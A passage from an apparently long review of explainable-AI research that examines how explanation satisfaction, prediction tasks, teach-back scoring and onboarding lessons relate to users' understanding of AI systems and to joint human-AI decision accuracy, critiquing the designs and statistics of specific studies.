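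Both scores are low partly because of the design. Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model's wording sounded sure or unsure regardless of its internal confidence, so the wording was often misleading. This doesn't affect the comparison between lengths, because each length came with the same mix of wordings. In another experiment, where people saw the models' normal explanations, they scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their errors that the explanations didn't convey.

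The researchers then looked only at existing ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. People judged these answers more accurately. Saying "I am not sure" when the model's confidence is low may therefore help users more than giving another paragraph of reasons, although the researchers did not test this in a new experiment.

Confidence in an answer is not the same as satisfaction with an explanation, and most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the reasons they read. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. They were no more accurate than the models alone, answering 51% of questions correctly with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. These figures combine all kinds of explanation, so they don't isolate the effect of length on people's decisions.

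### When satisfaction and performance go together

In the pension experiment, people who were more satisfied with the practice section also tended to make smaller errors in the test (correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and errors). The same was true of people who gave higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI itself was hardly related to errors (−0.07, not significant).

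A correlation of −0.39 is moderate, and satisfaction with practice accounts for about 15% of the variation in errors. Satisfaction probably didn't cause any of that variation. People filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after every answer. One of the statements was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and anyone who had just done well would tend to agree. *Beyond Satisfaction* likewise concludes that people felt more satisfied when they performed well, whatever kind of explanation they had read.

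Performance can also differ between groups that report similar understanding. In an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified items alone or with an AI helper. They were right 78.0% of the time alone and 79.0% when they saw only the helper's decisions. With two kinds of explanation, accuracy was 82.5% and 81.5%, both significantly higher than working alone, but self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations also seem to add 2.5 to 3.5 points over seeing only the AI's decisions, but this gain is less certain because the significant results are for comparisons with no AI.

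### What the ratings are good for

Low satisfaction ratings are probably more informative than high ones. People gave high ratings to explanations that contained nothing, but the eight volunteers who tried the satisfaction scale mostly marked down explanations that were sparse or partly false. Responses to individual items can also help designers find faults, such as a lack of detail or no guidance on how to use the system, and fix them before running an expensive experiment on decisions.

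Ratings may also help predict adoption, since people who dislike an AI's explanations may stop reading them or stop using the AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference could predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow it, and they recommend using such ratings alongside measures of performance. This seems sensible, but all of these experiments were too short to show whether people would keep using a system they had rated highly.

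The pension study changed the information in the explanations while satisfaction with the AI stayed about the same. Testing the first hypothesis, that satisfaction causes better performance, would take an experiment that changes satisfaction while keeping the information the same. Researchers could write a plain version and a more polished version of each explanation, with the same facts in both, and randomly assign people to one version or to AI-only advice. If the polished version raised satisfaction but not accuracy, that would count against the hypothesis. If it raised both, the researchers would still have to check that polishing hadn't made the facts easier to understand, for instance by testing what people had learned about the AI.

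Researchers would also have to rule out that polishing only made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. One solution is to choose cases so that the AI is right exactly half the time, because following it more often indiscriminately wouldn't improve people's scores. People should rate their satisfaction before they learn their scores, so that a good result can't raise their ratings. The experiment would also need to be large, since the effect of polishing could be as small as the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis.

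## Measuring understanding with prediction and explanation tasks

Testing the second hypothesis requires measuring users' mental models, which researchers can't observe directly. Users tend to overrate their understanding of the AI, as they did with the loan model, so asking them how well they understand it isn't enough. Researchers therefore ask them to predict the AI's outputs or explain how it works.

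### Building a prediction task

Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, ran a prediction task that shows the usual steps. They invented an AI that judged whether historical documents were forged, because few people have prior beliefs about this subject. It followed simple rules that the 113 participants didn't know:

- It classed any document of up to 50 words as forged.
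- It classed a document of 51 to 150 words as forged if the parchment was light or medium, and as authentic if it was dark.
- It classed any longer document as authentic.

The AI ignored the year of the document. After some practice, participants predicted the AI's verdict on eight new documents, four of which it classed as forged. For each document, they also rated their confidence from 0 to 6 and wrote down a reason. Each correct prediction earned them 50 cents.

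The AI's output has to stay hidden until people have answered, or they could copy it. Confidence ratings help separate knowledge from luck, since someone who guesses on eight two-option cases will get six or more right about one time in seven. The ratings also identify people who are sure of a wrong prediction, which is more worrying than not knowing.

Asking people to write down the reasons for their predictions shows what they based them on. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the next move of an AI that played Pacman, a maze game. Some saw a plain screenshot and others a saliency map of the objects that most influenced the AI. Both groups predicted about equally well overall. On one trial, 75% of the people with screenshots predicted that Pacman would go left, and all but one of their reasons mentioned the cherry on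 that side. With the saliency map, 60% predicted that it would keep moving down, and their reasons focused on the dots below. A human player would probably want the cherry, so the people with screenshots may have been predicting what they would do themselves.

Researchers also have to decide which cases to include. Typical cases test whether people know what the AI normally does, and unusual ones test whether their beliefs hold beyond the examples they have seen. Cases that the AI gets wrong test whether people know where it fails. The study of forged documents couldn't test this because the documents were hypothetical, so the AI's answers about them couldn't be right or wrong.

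In a harder version of the task, people predict how the output would change if the input were different. The fraud analyst might see a transaction that the model passed and predict what it would have done with a different delivery address. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation, and they call predicting the output on a new case forward simulation. Counterfactual simulation tests beliefs about what drives the AI's output, not just memory of similar cases. If most of the changes make no difference, people can score well by repeating the original output, so about half of the changes should reverse it.

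### Why raw scores mislead

Someone who knows the subject well can often predict an accurate AI without knowing anything about it. Suppose the fraud model is right 80% of the time, and an analyst who is right 90% of the time always predicts that it will give her own answer. Since there are only two options, her prediction is correct when she and the model are both right or both wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, h is hers and their errors are independent, her score is:

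```
score = a·h + (1−a)·(1−h)
      = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10
      = 0.74
```

She correctly predicts 90% of the model's right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones. Her overall accuracy of 74% therefore reflects her knowledge of fraud rather than an understanding of the model.

A second analyst is just as skilled as the first but knows that the model usually misjudges first-time customers. As in the earlier example, the model is right on 77 of 90 transactions by returning customers and on 3 of 10 by first-time customers. For first-time customers, the second analyst predicts that the model will give the opposite of her own answer.

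| What the analyst predicts | Score when the model is right | Score when it is wrong | Score on 100 ordinary cases | Score if half the cases are model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own answer every time | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| The opposite for first-time customers | 87% | 38% | 77% | 62.5% |

Knowing the model's main weakness raises the score by only three points on ordinary cases, a difference that a small study would probably miss. It raises the score by 28 points on cases the model gets wrong, and by 12.5 points on a test in which the model gets half the cases wrong.

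Uneven outputs cause a similar problem. If the model flags only 5% of transactions, someone who always predicts "not flagged" scores 95%. Researchers can prevent this by including equal numbers of each output.

Balancing the cases in this way stops people from scoring well just by knowing the right answers, but they can still score well by making the same mistakes as the AI. If the analyst and the model were wrong about exactly the same transactions, she could predict the model's answers perfectly by giving her own. Researchers can check for this by also asking people for their own answers.

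An explanation shown during the test can also reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. They list three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction. The study of forged documents also let people see explanations during the test. For a 40-word document on dark parchment, one kind of explanation showed that the verdict would change if the document had 51 words. Anyone who had noticed that the AI accepted longer documents could infer that it had rejected this one, without knowing the cut-off.

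### Testing people before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal tried to avoid these problems in their own experiment. They tested 32 students on two kinds of model. One kind judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models were right a little over 80% of the time. The forward test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 cases with the right answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
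2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the first 16.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output on the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, its correct answer and the model's output, and predicted the output for a changed version of the case. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. In both tests, the model was right on half of the original cases.

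The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME and Anchor identify the features behind an output, and Anchor states them as a rule that makes the output very likely. The prototype method shows a similar case from the training data. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes. The fifth combines the other four. The table gives the change in prediction accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

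| | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on income (95% interval 2 to 20 points) and the prototype method in the counterfactual test (1 to 18). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. Most of the other intervals extend about ten points either side of the estimate, so the experiment can't rule out useful gains from the other methods. It gives some reason to doubt that combining explanations helps, since the combined version had no clear advantage over its parts.

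One of the test questions shows how an explanation can fail. A model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the model rated the sentence as negative. Anchor's rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the changed one. After seeing the various explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted the change.

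Practice could have contributed to any improvement, though Hase and Bansal attribute it to the explanations alone. By the second round, students had also studied the 16 cases twice and answered the same questions before. A comparison group that repeated everything without explanations would have measured the effect of practice. The practice effect was probably small, since several of the changes were close to zero or negative. The forward test also depends on memory, and some students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

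Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The range was similar for income. The ratings may still be informative, but they are no substitute for testing understanding.

### Better predictions without better decisions

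A fair prediction task can still measure knowledge that doesn't help with decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The model predicted the same price for each apartment in all four conditions, except for one unusual apartment described below.

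After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. This allowed the researchers to measure three things separately:

```
error in predicting the model = | model's price − user's guess of the model's price |
distance from the advice      = | model's price − user's own estimate |
error in the final decision   = | actual price − user's own estimate |
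```

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula of a two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting the model's prices. But they followed those prices no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, and their final estimates were not meaningfully more accurate. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

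The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers had made up this apartment, so it had no actual price, but people without a model valued it lower than people with one. Among people with a model, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. The other apartment was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, for which the two models gave different prices. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model for this apartment in either experiment.

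Information overload seems to be the reason, as the formula may have drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

These results don't show that understanding a model is useless. The formula was on the screen while people predicted the model's price, so a good prediction may have required only arithmetic. The prediction also became redundant once the model's price appeared. To correct the price, people needed to realise that the formula didn't account for how odd it is to have three bathrooms and one bedroom, and the prediction task didn't measure whether they did. Similarly, in the experiments of Buçinca and colleagues, people predicted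 the AI equally well with both styles of explanation but caught more of its errors with one of them.

### When there are many possible outputs

Scoring predictions as right or wrong works less well when an AI has many options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict four of an AI's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares, in which four in a row wins. Ten people predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. The fourth move won the game, so predicting it took no special knowledge of the AI. So few people predicted the other three correctly that comparing groups with different explanations was almost impossible.

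The researchers proposed giving partial credit based on how the AI itself rated the square that a person chose:

```
loss in value = AI's value for its own move − AI's value for the predicted move
loss in rank  = AI's rank for the predicted move − AI's rank for its own move
```

The value here is the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Someone who picks the AI's second choice is always off by one rank, but the loss in value depends on how close the AI's top two values were. On the first move, the AI valued its best square at 0.212 and the next best at 0.201, a difference of 0.011. On the second move, the difference was 0.043, about four times as large.

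Partial credit seems fairer than scoring every miss as zero, but in this experiment it showed only one significant difference between the eight groups. On the first move, people with one particular pair of explanations chose worse-ranked squares (p = 0.04). With several moves and measures to test, this could easily be due to chance. The method also requires the AI's values for moves it didn't make, which users of commercial systems can rarely access.

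### Predicting a language model from its explanations

A language model can produce almost any text, so researchers have to narrow down what people should predict. Suppose a model says you can't take a dog on a certain train because the operator bans all animals. A reader would expect it to say that cats aren't allowed either. If it says they are, the explanation was a poor guide to the model's answers, however convincing it seemed.

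*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested explanations this way, by having people infer a model's answer to a changed question from its original answer and explanation. They had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge for anything it left out. This is a reasonable test of the explanation, but a correct prediction may still depend heavily on what the reader already knew.

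Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer outputs. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise related news stories, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. The researchers think the test may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge, which seems plausible. If a model explains that it puts the main event first, a reader can apply this to another story, but the reason for one medical suggestion may not help them predict the next.

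To find out what the explanation adds, researchers also need to know how well people predict without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures this by testing people and language models in two phases, as Hase and Bansal did. A closely related earlier study had tested only with explanations.

Each explanation needs several changed questions, and paying people to answer them all is expensive. Many researchers therefore use a second language model, called a simulator, to make the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, with and without explanations from two Qwen models. The explanations came from conversations in which the Qwen models had behaved oddly or made mistakes, and they didn't improve the simulators' predictions. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain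 themselves better. The new explanations improved the predictions of weak simulators but worsened those of strong ones. The trained models confidently described what would change their behaviour but were often wrong.

The form of the explanation may matter more than these results suggest. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), two 2026 papers by Hong and Roth found that a model's own step-by-step reasoning was much more useful for predicting its answers on changed inputs than a description of which features had mattered. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes the same comparison and connects such tests to the broader aim of knowing when a model is likely to be right and what its limitations are.

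Simulators are a doubtful substitute for people, however. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* is about simulators that can bypass the explanation. A strong simulator may predict another model's answer from the question alone, perhaps because the two models learned from similar text. An explanation that would help a person could then seem useless, or one that nobody needed could seem adequate. Evidence is still limited on whether people can predict the behavior of current language models from the models' explanations.

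### Asking people to explain the AI

An explanation task can draw out beliefs that a set of predictions might never touch. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven methods for studying mental models, most of which ask people to describe or judge something. These are the ones most relevant here:

| Task | What the user does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | Explains in her own words how the AI works | Transcribing and coding the answers takes a long time |
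| Diagram | Draws the parts of the system and how they connect | Drawing takes time |
| Fault-finding | Identifies what is wrong with a given explanation | Researchers have to plant the faults |
| Nearest match | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to what she believes | People can overestimate their understanding |
| Comparison with an expert | Lists an explanation's good and bad points, then sees an expert's list | It may not draw out the whole mental model |

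Another weakness of fault-finding is that people often find ways to defend a simple but mistaken belief. Psychologists call these defences knowledge shields. Someone convinced that the fraud model checks every address might dismiss a contrary example as a one-off.

General questions about how an AI works may also miss what matters for decisions. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests asking people whether they can imagine situations where the AI would make errors or lead to bad decisions. This question seems particularly good for testing the second hypothesis.

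Explaining something also helps people learn it. If participants describe the AI before they start making decisions, doing so may improve their mental models and so change what the researchers wanted to measure. Putting the explanation task last or giving it to a separate group is safer.

### Scoring an explanation against an expert's

To score a description, researchers break it into propositions, which are single claims that link two or more concepts. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with an expert's account of a car's cruise control, in which they count six propositions. They don't list all six, but the account divides naturally into these:

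1. A magnet is mounted on the drive shaft.
2. The control unit detects the shaft's rotation from the magnet.
3. The control unit calculates the car's speed.
4. The control unit controls an electric motor.
5. The motor connects to the accelerator linkage.
6. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it.

Suppose a driver makes five statements. She says that the unit works out the car's speed, that it controls a motor and that the motor moves the accelerator. She also says that the unit measures speed by satellite and that it steers the car. Her first three statements match the expert's and the other two are false, so her scores are:

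```
completeness = matching statements / expert's propositions = 3 / 6 = 50%
correctness  = true statements / user's statements         = 3 / 5 = 60%
```

Both scores are necessary. A driver who says only that the unit calculates the car's speed, one of the six facts, scores 100% for correctness but 17% for completeness. A driver who mentions all six facts and adds six false claims scores 100% for completeness but 50% for correctness.

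The 2018 and 2023 papers blur this distinction. They suggest calculating the percentage of propositions "in the user's explanation that are also in the expert's explanation" as a sign of completeness. Taken literally, this means dividing by the number of statements the user made, which gives 60% in the example and 100% for the driver who made a single true statement. Measuring completeness requires dividing by the number of propositions in the expert's account.

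A statement can also be true without matching any of the expert's propositions. In the papers' example, a person reviewing the expert's account objects that cruise control doesn't detect the engine speed. The objection is consistent with the account, in which the unit measures the rotation of the drive shaft, but it matches none of the six propositions. If one of the driver's two unmatched statements had been true, her correctness would have been 80% and her completeness still 50%. Coders therefore need to check whether each unmatched statement is true before counting it as an error.

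Simple counts also treat every fact as equally important, although a driver needs to know how to disengage the cruise control more than where the magnet is. It is unclear who could write the expert's account of a large neural network, because nobody fully understands how one reaches its outputs. It is easier to set a standard for where the AI fails, since researchers can measure its accuracy on different kinds of cases and compare users' beliefs with the results.

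### When the two kinds of task disagree

Anderson and colleagues used both kinds of measure in a study of an AI that played a simple strategy game. They published a first version as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and a journal article in 2020. Koujalgi and colleagues later reanalysed the predictions. The AI controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. It had learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each attack would earn.

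The 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science, watched the AI make 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted which quadrant it would attack and explained their reasoning. They then saw what it did. One group saw only the AI's decision. Another also saw bars that broke down the expected points by source, such as damage to enemies. A third saw heat maps of the objects that most affected the AI's estimates, and a fourth saw both the bars and the heat maps.

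People who saw both kinds of explanation had significantly higher mental-model scores at the end than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The reported statistics imply a fairly large difference, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The bars seem to have contributed more than the heat maps. Scores were significantly higher among everyone who saw bars than among everyone who didn't, while the evidence for an effect of heat maps was weaker (p = 0.09).

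However, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the AI's attacks. Koujalgi and colleagues still found no significant difference when they gave partial credit, whether they measured the loss in rank (p = 0.59) or in value (p = 0.87). This may be partly because almost everyone got some decisions right and almost nobody got certain others, which left little room for explanations to make a difference. People may also have picked up the vocabulary of the explanations. Someone who has looked at labelled bars for an hour can mention the AI's rewards in an answer, but may not be able to work out which quadrant offers the most points.

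The study of forged documents had a similar result. One group saw explanations that changed only what the AI ignored, such as the year. This group was better than every other group at rating which features mattered to the AI, by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations, but the paper reports no significant difference in their predictions. This evidence is weak, partly because the printed test statistic for the predictions would give a p-value of about 0.05, not the reported 0.217, so one of the two is probably wrong. Mertes and colleagues also moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, which left only about 45 of the 113 people in the three groups with explanations and undid much of the random assignment.

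Earlier research on other machines also found mismatches. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior. The people in Berry and Broadbent's experiments also performed better than their understanding would suggest. People can learn from practice what a system will do without being able to explain it, so an explanation task may underestimate what they know. But *Measures for explainable AI* also cites studies in which different methods gave similar results.

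*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method because the results can differ. In Anderson and colleagues' tank game study, the mental-model scores gave evidence that the explanations had taught people something, but the predictions did not. With the mental-model scores alone, the researchers might have concluded that people could now anticipate the AI. For research on joint performance, the most useful combination is probably a prediction task with a separate score for the AI's errors, followed by a question about when the AI is likely to fail. Someone who does well on both probably knows where to distrust the AI and can recognise such a case when it comes up.

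## Experiments that change what users understand

Users with better mental models can perform better simply because they are more attentive. Suppose 100 analysts use the fraud model. Half are attentive and decide 85% of cases correctly, and the other half decide 75% correctly. Among the attentive analysts, 35 have noticed that the model misjudges first-time customers, compared with 15 of the others. Suppose nobody acts on this knowledge, so it has no effect on accuracy. The 50 analysts who know about the weakness still average 82% accuracy, compared with 78% for the 50 who don't know about it.

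Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* that, in their earlier work, they trained people to recognise where a simulated AI did much worse or much better than humans. Only half of the participants could describe these areas correctly, and they performed significantly better than the rest. But everyone had received the training, so the comparison is between people who learned from it and people who didn't.

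A better design teaches a random half of users about the AI and compares everyone who had the lesson with everyone who didn't. In the example, both groups of analysts would average about 80%, which would correctly show no effect. The lesson has to change what people believe about the AI, or the experiment can't test whether those beliefs affect performance. Ideally it also leaves their skill at the task unchanged, because an analyst who gets better at recognising fraud will make better decisions whatever she believes about the AI.

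Researchers also have to choose what to teach users. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing when it errs. A lesson can improve one without changing the other.

### Teaching the mechanism

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender works. They built an internet radio service on which users could start a station by naming an artist, then adjust it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with them or giving general rules, such as to prefer garage rock. The researchers called these adjustments debugging. Of the 62 participants, only one had a background in computer science.

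Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on using the service. A randomly chosen group of 30 had another 15 minutes on how it works internally, including how it determines that two artists are similar, which features it extracts from audio files and where its descriptive words come from. Participants then used the service at home and returned on the fifth day.

The researchers tested understanding at the beginning and end with six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Each answer scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to +24.

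The group that had the extra lesson scored significantly higher on the first day (p = 0.004) and still did on the fifth (p < 0.001). Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so using the service taught people little.

The main outcome was how satisfied people were with their playlists, since there is no right answer to what someone wants to hear. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.129). If the researchers subtracted the groups in the same order as in their other tests, the sign of the result means that people without the extra lesson were slightly more satisfied. Understanding at the end of the study did not predict satisfaction either (p = 0.27).

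Kulesza and colleagues instead emphasise that people whose scores improved most between the two tests were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = 0.041). There was weaker evidence that these people were also more satisfied with the playlists (p = 0.053). The score changes explain only 6% to 7% of the variation in people's answers. They are also partly small-sample noise, since a participant gained eight points by switching one answer from confidently wrong to confidently right.

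This second result is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the lesson but not how much anyone's score changed afterwards. A person whose station responded well to her adjustments could have learned which controls worked from how it responded. The researchers argue against this explanation because improvement was correlated with making more adjustments in the group with the extra lesson (0.39) but not in the other group (0.01). With about 30 people in each group, however, a gap that large between two correlations could easily arise by chance (p of about 0.13).

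The randomised comparison therefore does not support the hypothesis that better mental models improve results, but it is a weak test. The service had songs by only about 5,300 artists, and some participants complained about the selection. Someone who knew exactly how to ask for a certain kind of music would still be disappointed if the library didn't have it.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a language model in *From Use to Oversight*, but theirs had an objective outcome. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a job cover letter. The assistant, which used GPT-3.5, offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever the writer pressed a key. The researchers used a second prompt to insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

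Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model proposes likely continuations of the text and the program filters them before showing a selection. People who saw the longer video did better on questions about this mechanism (p < 0.01). They did worse on a question about whether the assistant relies on AI, which the researchers attributed to misreading.

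People who understood the mechanism wrote letters with more errors per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, according to the writing checker Grammarly. The researchers had expected them to write better letters. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, but rated the assistant as easier to use. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how raters judged the letters' relevance, flow and tone.

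Rismani and colleagues suggest that people trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. That is plausible, but the evidence for harm is fragile. The researchers used a one-sided test, which is meant for results in the predicted direction, but the result went the other way. A two-sided test on the printed statistic still gives a p-value of about 0.025. Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted flawed suggestions, but they did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters. In a pilot with eight people, the pattern was reversed, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who learned the mechanism and 22% of those accepted by the rest.

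The video taught participants a good deal about the assistant but didn't mention its main weakness, spelling mistakes, and that omission may matter more than what they learned. An accurate account of how a language model continues a sentence gives nobody a reason to expect spelling mistakes, because such models rarely make them and the researchers had added these on purpose. Most people in both groups said afterwards that they had noticed errors in some suggestions, but knowing that an AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough to catch each one while writing under time pressure.

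Knowing how a system works can still help when it implies where the system will fail. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier research on adaptive cruise control, in which drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to operate it. They also cite the music study as evidence that teaching the mechanism made people more satisfied, but the study's randomised comparison does not show this. People don't always work out what a mechanism implies, however. In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, even seeing the model's whole formula did not reliably help participants correct its worst mistake.

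### Making errors easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied how easily people could learn when an AI was wrong, and left out the mechanism. Participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. The player could accept its label or press a button that computed the correct one.

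The game generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not get better at spotting them. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, then:

```
expected gain from accepting = 4·p − 16·(1 − p) cents
```

Accepting a recommendation from Marvin, the AI, earned players money on average only if the chance that it was right was above 80%. They therefore had to work out which objects Marvin got wrong and press the button for those instead. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

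The researchers hired 25 people for each condition. Players scored higher when all of Marvin's errors fell under one combination of two features, such as small circles, than when they fell under two such combinations. Scores generally fell when the objects had more features, which gave players more possible patterns to consider. The researchers concluded that two equally accurate AI systems can lead to different joint performance because one system's errors are easier to learn.

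In other conditions, the researchers made the pattern less reliable:

| Marvin's accuracy on objects that fit the error pattern | Its accuracy on all other objects | Average gain from accepting on other objects | Players' choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 15% | 100% | 4 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 30% | 100% | 4 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
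| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% correct |

The payoffs also changed in the last row, so the result may not mean that people can't learn an error pattern with exceptions on both sides. A player who knew the pattern perfectly would gain only one cent on average by accepting Marvin's answer, and would sometimes lose 16. Pressing the button every time would cost her very little. Some players may have understood Marvin well enough and decided that trusting it wasn't worth the risk.

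This game is the clearest evidence that knowing when an AI errs can determine joint performance, since players had no task skill to improve and no explanations to read. But the game is artificial because this knowledge was the only way to earn money, so it can't show how much such knowledge matters when people also have their own view of the answer, as a fraud analyst does. It also had no separate test of understanding, and the researchers inferred what players believed from the same choices that produced their scores.

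The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players because they wanted to remove people who weren't trying. That probably removed some who tried and failed to find the pattern, so the improvement over time may look more typical than it was. Comparisons of different error patterns deserve more attention, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes them as scarce.

### First impressions

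The cases people happen to see first can shape what they believe about an AI. Bansal and colleagues traced the choices of one player whose AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. After several more losses she learned to override it on the blue ones too, but then made another mistake on a red one. She acted correctly only from about the 45th round, apparently once she realised that colour didn't matter. If her first loss had been on a blue circle, she might have started with a different wrong rule.

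People can also become more confident in wrong beliefs without any new evidence. In the music study, people without the extra lesson rated their confidence in their account of the recommender at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day of use and 5.25 on the fifth. By then they were about as confident as the group with the lesson (5.3), although their test scores had not significantly improved.

Neither study was designed to vary the order of events, so their findings describe how beliefs develop but don't measure the effect of order. An experiment could show everyone the same cases and randomly assign some people to see the AI's errors early and others to see them late. Both groups would have the same evidence by the end, so any difference in their beliefs or decisions would come from the order. Such experiments matter because users keep learning as they work, while research has typically treated them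 as "static recipients of AI recommendations" (*Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025).

### Telling people where the AI fails

Developers can tell users about an AI's weaknesses instead of leaving users to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw a simulated AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus descriptions of where the AI was weak.

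Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five from one group where it was weak and one of five from another. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When such an item came up, the third group of participants saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone with the AI had been told that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

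People with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone on reviews (by 6 to 22 points) and on birds (by 0 to 16 points), but not on satellite images, where people alone were already about 90% accurate. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the AI's advice and the descriptions. Adding the descriptions to the advice made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, though with 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

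The descriptions clearly helped with one weak group, two kinds of woodpecker that the AI tended to confuse. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions removed that loss. However, a user who is told that the AI confuses two species can guess that the right answer is the one it didn't give. The users may have learned something about the AI, or they may have used the description as a hint about the bird.

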